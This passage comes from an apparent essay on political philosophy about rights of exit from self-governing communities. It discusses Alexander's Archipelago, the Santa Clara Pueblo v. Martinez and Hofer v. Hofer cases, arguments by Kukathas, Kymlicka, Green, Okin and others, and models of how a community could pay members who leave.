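The critic suspects that the islands would in practice fill up with people the rich no longer need, such as the homeless and the unskilled. A free galleon does little to address this concern, but an equal share per head would address much of it. Alexander does mention reparations and taxes on wealthier communities to benefit poorer ones, though he leaves the amounts open.

Another objection is that a person who surrenders all decisions to a community is not free merely because she chose it. Archipelago allows a charter to give members a vote but doesn't require it, and a subject of one of the monarchies who dislikes a new law can only obey or leave.

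The critic's case is strongest on UniGov. Alexander does not explain who serves in its army, who commands it, who writes the lessons for children, or what say the communities have over the taxes they pay. He has the islanders love UniGov as the protector of their differences, in a passage that, as the critic notes, opens with "In my fantasy". A defender could add a council of communities, but the conflict between the nine hundred and the hundred would return. If each community had one vote, the hundred could block anything, and if each person had one vote, the nine hundred could use UniGov to govern the hundred. Requiring a majority of both communities and people would protect each side from the other, though UniGov might then fail to act when a new kind of spillover appeared.

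What counts as a spillover is also a matter of judgement. Carbon emissions are an easy case because the damage is physical. But the observant might complain that the open workshops across the river tempt their children to break the Sabbath. If UniGov takes their side, it brings back the loose principle of harm and enforces it with an army. If it does not, the observant will have to protect their way of life themselves by controlling what their members see and where they go.

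### Walls that also keep people in

In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Max Ramsahoye (2026) uses two properties to describe how a world of many communities might turn out. *Cultural integrity* is how well communities keep their way of life over time, by passing it on to children and absorbing newcomers. *Membrane permeability* is how easily people and ideas cross the borders between communities.

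| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong cultures** | Enclosure: communities keep their ways of life, and their members cannot leave | Meta-utopia: many distinct cultures, with free movement between them |
| **Weak cultures** | Collapse: communities lose their identity, and no outside influence revives them | Takeover: one culture spreads until it has replaced the others |

Ramsahoye hopes for strong cultures with open borders, which is roughly what Alexander wanted. Advanced AI makes it harder to keep both. A state or movement could tailor propaganda to each person's psychology, or shift a population's values so gradually that people experienced every step as their own choice. A community that feared this would have good reason to filter what comes in. But it could use the same technology to screen every message from outside, or even to produce members who never want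 to leave.

Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one part of *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, calls this the Symmetry Problem. A community that closes its borders to protect its culture also traps its members, silences dissent and stops learning from other ways of life. A world of closed communities could arise without anyone planning it, because if undefended communities keep losing their cultures, the most closed ones will survive. Aggarwal thinks the outcome depends on whether communities can defend themselves selectively, which he regards as an open question about how attack and defence will compare.

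Permeability covers both what a community lets in and whom it lets out, and separating the two removes part of the conflict. A monastery may refuse visitors and newspapers and still let any monk leave. A designer can likewise let anyone leave while letting communities choose whom to admit, as Alexander does. Ramsahoye also wants free entry, which would be risky for small communities. If 150 of the observant moved in with the hundred, the newcomers could outvote them and close the workshop on the Sabbath.

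Information is harder to separate from exit, because people don't ask to move to places they have never heard of. In Archipelago, whoever governs a community decides how much contact it has with the outside, and a member who is curious about other islands has no right to overrule them. UniGov's lessons for children are an exception, and strict founders would see them as very much like the broadcasts that UniGov had promised to keep out. Ramsahoye accepts a similar exception. Communities should normally cooperate by choice, but if a regime uses its independence to lock its members in, outsiders may need to intervene, without violence, to free them.

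A narrower exception would ban broadcasts but let any adult ask for information in private, perhaps at the UniGov embassy. Nobody would have to see a billboard, and the unhappy daughter could find out where else she might live. But Alexander's argument about the donuts counts against this compromise. Some members who would have been content will ask because the embassy is there, and some of those will leave. The founders moved to an island because they believed what is within reach changes what people want. If they were right, they have a reason to keep the embassy out of sight, even though the daughter needs to know where it is.

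## Communities that oppress their own members

Alexander's unhappy daughter wants to leave her community, but some people who suffer under their community's rules want to stay. Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico, wanted her children to belong to the tribe in which she had raised them. Her lawsuit has become a standard case in the debate over how much power a community may have over its members.

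### Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez

The Pueblo is a Native American tribe that has existed for more than 600 years. At the time of the lawsuit, about 1,200 of its members lived on the reservation. In 1939 its council passed an ordinance that gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders, but not to the children of women who did. Outsiders could not join. Martinez married a Navajo man in 1941. Their children grew up on the reservation and spoke Tewa, the Pueblo's language, but as adults they could not vote in tribal elections or hold secular office. They had no right to inherit their mother's home or to stay on the reservation after her death.

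Martinez first tried to persuade the tribe to change the rule. When that failed, she and her daughter Audrey sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which forbids tribes from denying anyone the equal protection of their laws. The trial judge accepted that Audrey was a Santa Claran in everything but membership, but ruled for the Pueblo because its people would have to live with whatever rule was chosen. He wrote that overruling them, even for good reasons, would be "to destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it". The appeals court disagreed, noting that the ordinance was fairly recent, treated people differently by sex, and was a poor guide to who was culturally Santa Claran.

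In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Pueblo without deciding whether the ordinance was fair. Congress had let people detained by a tribe challenge their detention in federal court, and the justices concluded that it had deliberately provided no other remedy there, to protect tribal self-government. Martinez could still use the tribe's own institutions, but the council that had made the ordinance also held Santa Clara's judicial power.

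Defenders of tribal autonomy emphasize that a small nation kept control over its own membership against the courts of the country that conquered it. Critics object that members were left with a right that no independent court would enforce. One critic, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, finds it hard to understand how a group's sad history could justify denying its members basic rights.

Both sides can cite later events. Members voted overwhelmingly for a change, according to *Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012), and the Pueblo repealed the ordinance in December 2014. No court had forced it to, but 36 years had passed since the ruling. Under Santa Clara Pueblo's *Tribal Enrollment Code* (2026), a child born since the repeal may join through either parent if a majority of the council agrees. People born earlier face a longer process. Someone whose family the old rule excluded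 for several generations must apply on behalf of each generation, starting with the earliest, even if those relatives are dead. Adults who are accepted then spend up to two years as conditional members, who cannot vote and usually cannot hold tribal land. The application form asks whether applicants have ever disobeyed the council. The council need not give reasons for its decision, and no court may review it.

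A right to leave would not have given the Martinez family anything they asked for. The tribe had never admitted Audrey, so she had no membership to give up, and her mother did not want to leave. A scheme that relies on exit therefore also needs to provide for people who live in a community that excludes them.

### The right to leave as the only basic right

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas used the image of an archipelago before Alexander did, in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He describes a free society as a collection of communities that tolerate each other and are subject to few requirements. Andrew Fagan reconstructs the argument to criticise it in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’* (2006).

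Kukathas starts from the fact that people disagree about what makes a life good. Some do not value personal autonomy, the ability to question one's way of life and choose another, and even those who do value it live much of their lives by habit and accident. A state that required every community to promote autonomy would impose one disputed ideal on everyone. People with different ideals can still share a commitment to toleration, so Kukathas bases his theory on freedom of association. If people are free to associate, they must also be free to stop, and no authority may force anyone to become or remain a member. He concludes that the right to leave is the individual's only fundamental right, and that all other rights either derive from it or are for the community to grant.

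On this view, the neighbour in the Sabbath town has no legitimate complaint about the law that closes his workshop, and a woman has none about a rule that favours her brothers, provided they are free to leave. The principle still rules out some treatment of members. In *Thomas v. Norris*, a 1992 Canadian case, a man sued members of his own people who had seized him and put him through an initiation against his will. Kukathas can condemn what they did without relying on a theory of the good life.

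Kukathas's position also limits the outside power. An official who only has to establish whether people may leave needs to know much less about a community than one who has to judge whether its marriages are fair. The weak point is that Kukathas considers the community's authority over a woman legitimate if nobody stops her from leaving, whatever her reasons for staying. Most of his critics attack this inference.

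### Protection from outsiders, power over members

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka starts from people's freedom to question and revise the practices they grew up with, a value that Kukathas sets aside. He thinks cultures matter because they give people meaningful options. He therefore distinguishes *external protections*, which limit what outsiders can do to a community, from *internal restrictions*, which limit what its own members can do. Liberals can support an external protection such as an indigenous people's ban on selling its land to outsiders, because a richer and larger society could otherwise destroy the community by buying its land. But they must reject an internal restriction such as punishing members for changing their religion, because it takes away the freedom that made the culture valuable.

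Many rules both protect a group from outsiders and burden its own members. The Santa Clara ordinance limited how many people could claim a small tribe's land by disadvantaging women who married out. In *Culture Constrains*, the legal scholar Janet Halley restates Kymlicka's claim as saying that groups defending themselves against outsiders do not *necessarily* threaten the autonomy of insiders. She thinks cultural rights have much deeper problems than he allows. But his distinction can still be used to test whether a community could get the same protection without burdening its members. The Pueblo could have protected its land without favoring sons over daughters by excluding the children of all mixed marriages, or by admitting a fixed number of them regardless of which parent was the member.

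Kymlicka is much more cautious about who should apply such a test. Jeff Spinner-Halev (2001) points out in *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression, and the State* that Kymlicka expects immigrants to obey the ordinary law, with modest exemptions such as letting Sikhs ride motorcycles without a helmet. Kymlicka also thinks national minorities, such as indigenous peoples, ought to respect their members' rights, but he is unwilling to impose liberalism on them. In a case like Martinez, he can condemn the rule and still leave the tribe alone, which in practice brings him close to Kukathas. Communities that held their own shares of the world's resources would resemble national minorities far more than immigrants, so his reluctance would apply to almost all of them.

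### Rights against the group

In *Rights of Exit*, the legal philosopher Leslie Green (1998) argues that the freedom to leave a community is not enough to show that its members need no other protection. Churches, universities and families impose rules on their members that would be plainly unjust if a state imposed them on its citizens, and the usual excuse is that members are free to go. But citizens are often free to emigrate too, and few people think this entitles a government to censor them or to deny women the vote. Anyone who relies on exit must therefore show that leaving a community is so much less risky than leaving a country that its members need no further rights. Kukathas had answered that people may freely accept large risks. Green grants this but says the question is how the two risks compare.

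Leaving a community can be harder than leaving a country. An emigrant can keep her faith, language and marriage, but someone who leaves a closed religious colony may lose all three at once, along with her home and work. In *Hofer v. Hofer*, Canada's Supreme Court refused two expelled Hutterites any share of their colony's property.

Green had already argued, in *Internal Minorities and Their Rights*, that minorities inside a community need rights of their own. Members of a minority culture ask for protection because a majority can outvote them and they cannot easily stop belonging to the culture. Dissenters within the culture can give the same two reasons for wanting protection from it. A defender of group rights who accepts these reasons for protecting the culture needs a special reason to reject them when its dissenters ask for protection.

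Kukathas seems to recognize this problem, because at one point he says that communities would have to respect the liberal prohibition on "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment". Green replies that nothing in Kukathas's argument supports this limit. If staying is enough to make a community's authority legitimate, a member who stays has accepted the cruelty as well. If cruelty is wrong even when the victim could have left, then leaving is not her only fundamental right, and Kukathas needs to explain which other rights are fundamental and which are not.

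Green also gives a reason to be careful with appeals to tradition. In a Canadian dispute of the 1990s over who belonged to an indigenous people, there was evidence that a federal statute, not custom, had excluded women who married outside the group. Older practice had been more flexible. The Santa Clara ordinance was only two years old when Martinez married. An outside power that always defers to a community's present rules may end up defending a rule that one faction recently won or that outsiders introduced.

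Rights of this kind create a problem that Kukathas avoids. Somebody has to decide what they are, hear complaints and enforce the verdicts, and each added right gives the outside power another occasion to intervene in the community. Green's argument shows that the right to leave is not enough in principle, but whether adding other rights makes people safer in practice depends on who enforces them.

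### Why autonomy can make women less safe

The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar explains why women so often bear the burdens of a community's autonomy. Many communities have no territory and hold together through family law, which determines who belongs and distributes property and duties within the family. Both functions give the whole community an interest in women's marriages and children. A community that fears for its survival has more reason to control whom its daughters marry. When a state responds to that fear by handing over family law, it gives more power to the people who already make the rules, usually men. The measure protects the community from outsiders but leaves some of its members less safe within it, which Shachar calls the paradox of multicultural vulnerability.

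Shachar's main example is Israel, where rabbinical courts control marriage and divorce among Jews. Men have more power than women over whether a divorce takes place, so some women remain trapped in marriages they want to end. The right to leave the community gives such a woman what Shachar calls "a cruel zero-sum choice" between accepting all of its practices and abandoning all of them.

Shachar would divide authority instead. The community would decide who belongs and who is divorced, and the state would handle property and other practical consequences. In the Martinez case, the tribe could have kept refusing Audrey membership, but she would have received help such as an educational loan.

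Spinner-Halev objects that Audrey would have had some money but still no place in the tribe, and that in Israel, husbands who expected to pay more after a divorce might refuse to grant one more often. Both objections seem right about the powers that Shachar leaves with the community. In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), she partly answers them by proposing that members be able to take a particular matter to the other authority when their own fails them. A religious court that keeps losing its property cases to the state has a reason to treat women better. But this pressure depends on women being able to use the other court, and a woman whose brothers would throw her out for doing so will not bring a case.

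### Those who most need to leave

In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), Susan Okin argued that the people with the strongest reasons to leave a community are often the least able to, because the customs that harm them also keep them there. A formal right of exit therefore gives the least protection to the people who need it most. Her argument concerns girls and women in particular.

A lack of education can make it hard to leave. Where families or leaders see little point in schooling girls, a woman may be unable to read about her rights or earn a living outside the community. Wealthy democracies sometimes accept shorter schooling for both sexes, as the United States did for the Amish in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*.

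Early marriage can also make it hard to leave. Some families marry their daughters off young, with or without their agreement. By the time such a woman is old enough to think seriously about another life, she may have several children, and the community's rules on divorce and custody may force her to leave them behind if she goes. If inheritance favours sons, she will probably have no money of her own either.

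Okin's third reason is upbringing. A girl who learns from everyone she trusts that her purpose is to serve her family, and that she is less capable than her brothers, may never consider leaving. It would be misleading to say that she chose to stay.

When women are less able than men to leave a community, even the women who want to stay have less influence in it. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members who can leave an organisation are in a better position to be heard inside it. If the men of a community can manage outside it and the women cannot, its leaders have more reason to listen to the men.

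Okin's argument rests on facts that differ from place to place, and outsiders can get them wrong. In *Varied Moral World*, the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear a headscarf, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show white boys at school how they wished to be treated. French feminists who saw only subordination had misread them. Parekh also thinks Okin wants communities to reform before they receive group rights, and he calls this "impractical, dangerous, and counterproductive". His warning applies better to headscarves, whose meaning depends on the wearer, than to Okin's first two reasons, because an outsider can find out whether girls attend school, or who gets the children after a divorce, without interpreting anyone's motives.

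Okin cites research on immigrant girls in a Californian high school whose parents restricted them and often arranged their marriages. Nearly all of the girls in that research meant to be less strict with their own daughters. Spinner-Halev thinks this shows how strongly a liberal society influences the people who live in it. He worries more about long-established religious groups, whose own schools and camps shield families from that influence. His point is reassuring about immigrants in California, but it counts against schemes that give every community its own territory, such as Alexander's archipelago, because the girls would have no school in a wider liberal society to attend.

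Kukathas thinks that a person's capacity to leave is irrelevant to whether she is free to leave. On his view, a surgeon who would lose a large salary by resigning is still free to resign, because a high price does not make a choice forced. He returned to the subject in *Exit, freedom and gender* (Kukathas 2013), which opens with a letter that Raden Adjeng Kartini, a young Javanese noblewoman, wrote in 1899. She thought day and night about how to escape her country's customs. She believed she could break with the old traditions, but she was held more firmly by "the love I have for those who gave me life".

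Kartini's letter is a real problem for anyone who thinks leaving should be easy. No government could have removed the obstacle of her love for her parents, and a definition that counts her as unfree because of it would count almost everyone as unfree. But the obstacles on Okin's list are mostly ones that other people create and could stop creating, such as keeping a girl from school or taking a mother's children away. Kartini faced both kinds. Custom confined her to the house from about the age of twelve, and in 1903, as her family wished, she married a man who already had several wives. She died the following year, after giving birth. An outside power could have ended her confinement, although she might still have stayed for her father's sake.

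### When the reformer is a former oppressor

Okin's reasons seem to call for the state to send girls to school and rewrite divorce law. Spinner-Halev agrees that women should have equal rights, but objects that philosophers tend to assume the government is benevolent, when many minorities have lived under cruel ones.

Part of his objection concerns justice. A state that has mistreated a people for generations cannot fairly announce that it will now protect some of them from the others, and they have no reason to believe it. Including them in the vote does not help much, since the majority can impose its reform anyway. He compares the situation to Chinese rule in Tibet. People condemn that rule because of how China has treated the Tibetans, not because they think traditional Tibetan society was egalitarian.

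He also expects such reforms to fail. Governments have taken indigenous children from their parents, banned their languages and, in the United States in the 1950s, declared that whole tribes no longer existed. The results were disastrous, as some peoples fell into despair and others clung more tightly to whatever outsiders attacked.

Spinner-Halev's main example is Shah Bano, an Indian Muslim woman whose husband put her out of the house after more than forty years of marriage. She sued him for support. He then divorced her and argued that Muslim law required him to pay for only three months. India's Supreme Court sided with her, offered its own reading of the Koran, and called for a single civil code for all Indians. Muslims made up about 11 per cent of the population and had often suffered most in religious riots. Many of them saw the judgment as an attempt to absorb them into Hindu culture.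 After large demonstrations, Parliament passed a law to reverse it. In Egypt, a mostly Muslim legislature gave women the right to leave a marriage and met little protest. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison proves less than Spinner-Halev suggests, but it fits his claim that people care who changes their laws.

He thinks outsiders may step in when a group violates its members' basic rights to physical security and subsistence, whatever the group has suffered. He expects this will seldom be necessary among Native Americans, because leaving a tribe is comparatively easy. Members don't need a visa or have to cross an ocean, and they can see how other people live.

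Giving up membership in a tribe can be harder than moving away. Santa Clara Pueblo's *Tribal Membership; Regulation of Non-Members* (2025) requires an adult who wants to resign to appear before the council, which questions her to make sure she understands the consequences and then votes on whether to let her go. If the council agrees, she has 30 days to leave her home on Pueblo land. She loses the right to farm, hunt or gather wood there, and can never rejoin or apply to live there again. A member who helps her exercise any of her old rights risks a fine of up to $1,000. A small people with little land has good reason to stop former members from using it. But because the loss is permanent, she cannot try another life and then come back, so a cautious person may never resign.

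Indian and Israeli Muslims cannot leave their systems of family law so easily, and for them Spinner-Halev proposes that the state stop choosing who interprets the law. It should insist only that the community's elected representatives do so, rather than a few male clerics. He also wants the state to educate girls and help women find work, so that they can press for change themselves. This respects the community's right to govern itself, but it does not help a dissenter if most of her community, including most of its women, vote for the old rules.

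### A say at home

In the same article, Okin noted that many women in oppressive communities do not want to leave and should not have to. They want fair treatment where they are. What they value may exist only there, like the Sabbath town or a language that few outsiders speak. Leaving can also feel like letting the people who made the unfair rule win, since they keep the land and are rid of the person who complained.

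Departures can also hurt those who stay. Suppose a community of 1,000 adults decides by majority vote, and 520 of them want to let daughters inherit. If 50 of the reformers leave, only 470 of the remaining 950 adults support the change, and it fails. The people most likely to leave are those who care most about reform and have the education to manage elsewhere, so easy exit can make a community more conservative. The threat of leaving pushes leaders toward reform only where they need their members, as Alexander's factory owner needed his workers.

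The legal scholar Miriam Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that the debate has offered minority women two bad options. Either the state punishes harmful customs, which may put a woman's husband or father in prison and leave her poorer, or it only guarantees her right to leave, though in some countries no wider society would welcome her if she did. Zucker thinks both options treat the state as uninvolved, although discrimination and colonial rule often helped to create the conditions that trap women. She wants the state to start by addressing its own contribution, for instance by removing the discriminatory barriers that keep minority women from the welfare payments and legal aid they need to end a marriage and support their children afterwards.

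Zucker also proposes *gradational exit*, which would let a woman withdraw from one practice, or one part of community life, and remain a member in other respects. This is closer to what many dissenters want than moving to another island. It also doesn't rely on internal debate, which she distrusts because the obstacles that stop women from leaving tend to stop them from being heard as well. Among India's Parsis, for example, liberal men led reforms that made family law fairer to women, but women had no part in the process. The same worry applies to Spinner-Halev's elected representatives.

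Partial exit works best for rules that mainly affect the person who opts out, such as those on marriage or inheritance. It is much harder to reconcile with things that people can only have together, such as a town that keeps the Sabbath. A community may also decide that it does not want partial members and expel them.

Even a limited form of exit can take courage. Indian Muslim couples may choose secular law when they marry, but according to Spinner-Halev few do. A bride who suggests it may seem not to trust her future husband, and other Muslims may regard the couple as traitors. The people who would benefit most from the option therefore have to ask for it when asking is most awkward.

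### What a realistic right of exit requires

Okin's realistic right of exit requires more than permission to leave, and the disagreements above suggest what a designer would have to check. The six conditions in the table must all hold at once, because money is of little use to a woman who has nowhere to go, and having somewhere to go does not help if her family will punish her sister because she left.

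The last condition is the hardest to judge. The fact that someone stays is not evidence either way, since she may have thought about leaving and decided against it, as many contented believers do. The evidence has to come from how she grew up and what she was able to consider. She can also meet the condition while still feeling love or loyalty, as Kartini did.

| Condition | She has it if | She lacks it if |
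|---|---|---|
| Permission | She may go, and end her membership, without anyone's consent | Her leaders must approve her departure |
| Knowledge | She knows that she may leave, how to do it and how people live elsewhere | She cannot read, or her leaders control what she hears |
| Means | She can pay for the journey and support herself afterwards | She owns nothing and has never learnt a trade |
| A destination | Some other place must admit her, and she can build a decent life there | Every place she can reach turns her away or despises her |
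| Safety from reprisals | Nobody may punish her or the people she leaves behind | Her relatives threaten her, or keep her children from her because she left |
| A will able to form | She can imagine another life and judge for herself whether she wants it | Her upbringing has made leaving unthinkable |

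## What a member takes when leaving

Who holds the shares largely determines whether a woman who leaves her community has anything to live on elsewhere. Canadian courts have had to decide what members can claim on leaving when the community holds everything.

### Hofer v. Hofer

The Hutterites are a Christian group founded in 1528. They live in farming colonies of roughly 60 to 160 people and own everything in common. According to Becket's *Big Sky Colony v. Montana Department of Labor and Industry*, a case summary by one colony's lawyers, all members take a vow of poverty and promise to settle disputes without secular courts.

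Some members of the Interlake Colony in Manitoba joined another church, the Radio Church of God, and the colony expelled them. They sued for an equal share of its property. The Japanese legal scholar Yamamoto counts four plaintiffs in *宗教的共同体の構成員資格に関するルールへの介入*, a study of Canadian cases about membership of religious communities, though Green mentions two. The colony's articles of association, which new members had to sign, made the Hutterite faith a condition of membership.

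In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for the colony. Justice Ritchie wrote that anyone who submits to a colony's strict discipline does so freely, whether they were born there or chose to join. Justice Pigeon dissented. He thought that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion, that a church may not make rules that take this freedom away, and that a colony does so if it keeps everything when a member converts.

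The legal scholar Alvin Esau points out in *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes* that much more is at stake here than in most disputes over church property. Other believers who lose their church still have their homes, but a Hutterite usually lives and works in the colony from birth to death. Unless the colony makes her a gift, she leaves with only her skills. Thurlow, the judge in a later tax case, applied the Hofer ruling and held that members were entitled to subsistence from the colony but not to its profits.

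Canadian courts do insist on a fair procedure. In 1992 the Supreme Court cancelled the expulsion of several members of the Lakeside Colony because the colony had not given them proper notice. The colony then gave notice and expelled them again, and a Manitoba court upheld the second expulsion. People who had spent their whole lives at Lakeside had no right to any of its property.

Larger groups have done better. In the 1990s, the branch of the Hutterite church to which Manitoba's colonies belonged split into two factions, and both tried to take control of everything at several colonies. The leaders eventually agreed to divide those colonies' assets in proportion to each faction's numbers. In South Dakota, as Harvard Law School's *Hosanna-Tabor Helps Resolve Hutterite Colony Dispute* recounts, a judge held that the only solution for one divided colony was to dissolve it and give every member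 an equal part, but the state's supreme court backed away from this. The Manitoba agreement suggests that even people who reject private property will divide what they own to avoid years of litigation, but a handful of converts cannot put a colony under that kind of pressure.

### Signing away a share, or the right to leave

Ritchie's argument depends on consent, so it matters what people can consent to. Kymlicka sides with Pigeon because the colony's rule makes it very costly for members to change their beliefs. Yamamoto reports the legal scholar Dwight Newman's objection that some ways of life, including the Hutterites', are possible only with other people. If a court gives leavers part of the property, believers can no longer create a community in which nobody has a private stake. On this view, Kymlicka's position restricts people's autonomy by not letting them accept a rule they want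 to live under.

Stuart White offers a test for such rules, which Yamamoto also describes. An expulsion rule has some initial legitimacy if it serves the community's purpose. It loses that legitimacy if it damages the expelled person's opportunities, for instance by denying her education or property, but regains it if it protects the other members' ability to live by their convictions. White concludes that the Hutterite rule passes. But the test justifies the expulsion more clearly than the forfeiture. Once the convert has gone, the remaining members can live among fellow believers whether or not he takes something with him. Newman could reply that if a convert can claim a part on leaving, every member owned a part all along.

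John Stuart Mill gave two reasons for distrusting contracts that nobody can cancel. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that the law should not enforce an agreement by which a man sells himself into slavery. Other people should normally respect his choices because they value his freedom, but in selling himself he gives up all his later freedom, which defeats the purpose of respecting the choice. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom could not require that anyone be "free not to be free". In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he argued that people are usually the best judges of their own interests because they know how their lives are going, but someone who binds herself forever judges before she has that knowledge and cannot change her mind afterwards.

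The slavery argument supports a rule that nobody can sign away the right to leave. A woman may vow to stay in her community for life, and may keep the vow, but no outside power should force her to. The argument applies less easily to a share of resources. Mill made an exception for contracts about money or money's worth, and someone who gives away her land is still free to leave.

The argument from experience applies to property too, since a woman of twenty cannot know whether she will still be a believer at fifty. But it would also count against an irrevocable gift to a hospital, which few people want to ban. How much the giver has left matters more. An expelled Hutterite can look for a job, but if machines did nearly all the work and every resource already had a holder, a person who gave away their share might have no way to earn another. Giving it away would then come close to giving away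 the right to leave.

Land was less of a constraint in John Locke's account of emigration, which Green cites. Locke thought that someone who had merely lived under a government, without expressly joining it, could give up his land there and join another country or found a new one "in vacuis locis", in empty places. He could sell the land first and take the money with him, though the territory stayed behind. The convert from Interlake had nothing to sell, and if people had divided up all the world's resources, there would be no empty places for him either.

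A reasonable compromise is to let people give away part of their share permanently, but not the part they would need to live on elsewhere. Longer pledges could lapse unless the member renews them. Newman's objection still has some force, because a Hutterite with a reserve in her name has not given up everything. But a monk can live in complete poverty even if no court would enforce his vow. His community does lose the assurance that the other members will keep their vows.

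### A settlement of a thousand people

Suppose 1,000 people live in a settlement that holds 1,000 units of resources. They have fixed 600 units in shared works, such as a prayer house, waterworks and a power station, and can spend or move the other 400.

If leavers forfeit everything, everyone who stays gets richer each time someone leaves. A majority that expels half the settlement doubles what it holds per head, from 1 unit to 2. Most majorities would not expel their neighbours for money alone. But when the two sides already disagree about religion or schooling, the prospect of keeping the leavers' shares gives the majority one more reason not to compromise.

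If each leaver takes 1 unit, nobody gains by expelling anyone, because those who stay still have 1 unit per person. However, the settlement can give leavers only its free resources, which run out with the 400th departure. The 600 people who remain then own works worth 600 units but have no free resources left to repair them.

| People who have left | Units per head for those who stay, if leavers forfeit everything | Free units in the settlement, if each leaver takes 1 |
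|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 300 |
| 400 | 1.67 | 0 |
| 500 | 2 | 100 too few |

To pay the 401st leaver, the settlement has to sell some of the works or take them apart. Half a waterworks is worth less than half the value of a whole one. If the works sell in pieces for only a third of their value, the 600 units become 200. If everyone left, the first 400 people would get 1 unit each and the other 600 would get only a third of a unit each. Anyone who expects this has a reason to leave early, just as depositors rush to withdraw money from a bank they think will fail. A rumour could therefore empty a settlement even if most people would have preferred to stay.

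### Ways to pay a leaver

The settlement could pay each leaver in instalments, such as 0.2 units immediately and 0.04 a year for the next twenty years. If 400 people left at once, it would pay them 80 units in the first days and 16 a year after that. A yield of less than 2 per cent a year on its remaining 920 units would cover the yearly payments. But a leaver needs money most in her first year, when she has to find somewhere to live, and she would depend for twenty years on people who may consider her a traitor. She would be safer if the guarantor paid her the whole unit immediately and collected the instalments from the settlement.

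Another possibility is a common exit fund. If a hundred settlements of this size each contributed 2 per cent of their resources, the fund would hold 2,000 units, enough to give 2,000 of their 100,000 inhabitants 1 unit each. A settlement that lost many people in one year would not have to sell its waterworks. Canada already has a modest version of this. Yamamoto cites the legal scholar Denise Réaume, who argues that property is a smaller obstacle for expelled Hutterites than it seems, because they can apply for public income support, which the colonies help fund through their taxes.

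Income support may keep a leaver out of poverty, but it doesn't change what her old community gains from her departure. Neither does a fund to which every settlement contributes equally. A majority that expels half the members still nearly doubles its holdings per head, while other settlements bear most of the cost. To change that, the fund would have to charge a community more when more of its members leave, much as US unemployment insurance charges higher rates to employers who lay off more workers.

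Personal shares are a third solution. Each member of the settlement keeps her own unit and lends it to the community, 0.6 of it for a fixed term and 0.4 until she asks for it back. When she leaves, she takes the 0.4 with her and receives the rest at the end of the term. Even if all 1,000 people left on the same day, the 400 free units would be exactly enough to give each of them 0.4, so nobody needs to rush to leave before the others. The terms should end in different years, or the settlement would have to renew the loans for all its works at once.

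The legal scholars Hanoch Dagan and Michael Heller argue in *The Liberal Commons* (2001) that well-designed law can give people the benefits of sharing resources while keeping them free to leave. In the United States, someone who inherits land jointly with relatives can usually ask a court to divide or sell it, so one heir who wants cash can make the others lose their farm. A notice period, or a right for the others to buy her out first, would protect them while still letting her leave.

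Loans seem best for most communities, because they pay the leaver from her own share and give the others time to adjust. They would not suit the Hutterites, who object to private ownership itself. A fund that charges the colony after each departure would suit them better, since no member would own anything while she belonged. The colony would still lose resources when people left, which is what Newman wanted to prevent, but it would not have to treat its property as a set of private shares.

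### How leaving restrains rulers

What members can take when they leave also affects those who never leave. Suppose a woman's life outside the community would be worth 100 to her, by her own standards, but she would lose 25 in property, 5 in moving expenses and 10 in ties to family and friends if she left. She is better off staying until life inside falls below 60, and rulers who know this can make her life much worse before she leaves. If she can take her share and travel free, she loses only the 10 in ties and will leave once life inside falls below 90.

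| | She forfeits her share and pays for the move | Portable share and free passage | The same, but her family must shun her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life outside | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lost property | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lost ties | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| She leaves when life inside falls below | 60 | 90 | 60 |

The last column shows how rulers might respond. Some Anabaptist communities, the religious family that includes the Hutterites, enforce their rules by excommunication and shunning. If rulers can order a woman's relatives never to speak to her again, and this raises the value of the ties she loses from 10 to 40, they undo everything she gained from the portable share and the free ticket. A guarantor that can stop threats and violence still cannot easily make her relatives stay in contact with her.

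People also differ in how much they would lose by leaving. A mother whose children would stay behind might value her lost ties at 50. Without a portable share, she leaves only when life inside falls below 20; with one, she leaves when it falls below 50. The share raises this threshold as much for her as for the other woman, but her rulers can still treat her far worse before she would leave. She is safer if the community's rules must apply to everyone, because rulers who want to keep more mobile members then cannot single her out for worse treatment.

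A member's threat to leave restrains rulers only if they lose something when she goes, and rulers who have machines may not need her labour. If members can take their shares with them, rulers lose control of some resources with every departure, which gives them a reason to care even about members whose labour they do not need. This is probably the best argument for letting individuals hold the shares.

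### When the critics go first

Hirschman noticed in Nigeria that the state railway remained inefficient even though he had expected competition from lorries to improve it. The customers who cared most about quality, and were most likely to complain effectively, switched to the roads and no longer had any reason to complain. Because public money covered the railway's losses, its managers could ignore their departure.

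He thought the same could happen in politics. Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, because a critic abroad caused them less trouble than one at home. If shares are portable, a rich community might similarly pay its ten most effective dissidents to leave, accepting the loss of their 10 units to be rid of their opposition.

Hirschman later found a case in which departure and protest strengthened each other. In 1989, thousands of East Germans fled through Hungary, and others who did not want to go began to demonstrate, some shouting that they were staying. In a 1993 essay, he argued that the exodus had helped to bring the protesters out. For decades before that, East Germany had weakened its opposition by letting critics go to the West or forcing them to, but only a few dissidents left each year, whereas the 1989 exodus was sudden and visible to everybody.

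A designer could make departures more useful to those who remain by letting a leaver keep her vote for a year, or return within that time on the same terms. She could then leave in protest without deciding at once whether to leave for good. The community would have to keep her place open, which becomes a larger burden as more people use the right.

### Common property in the kibbutzim

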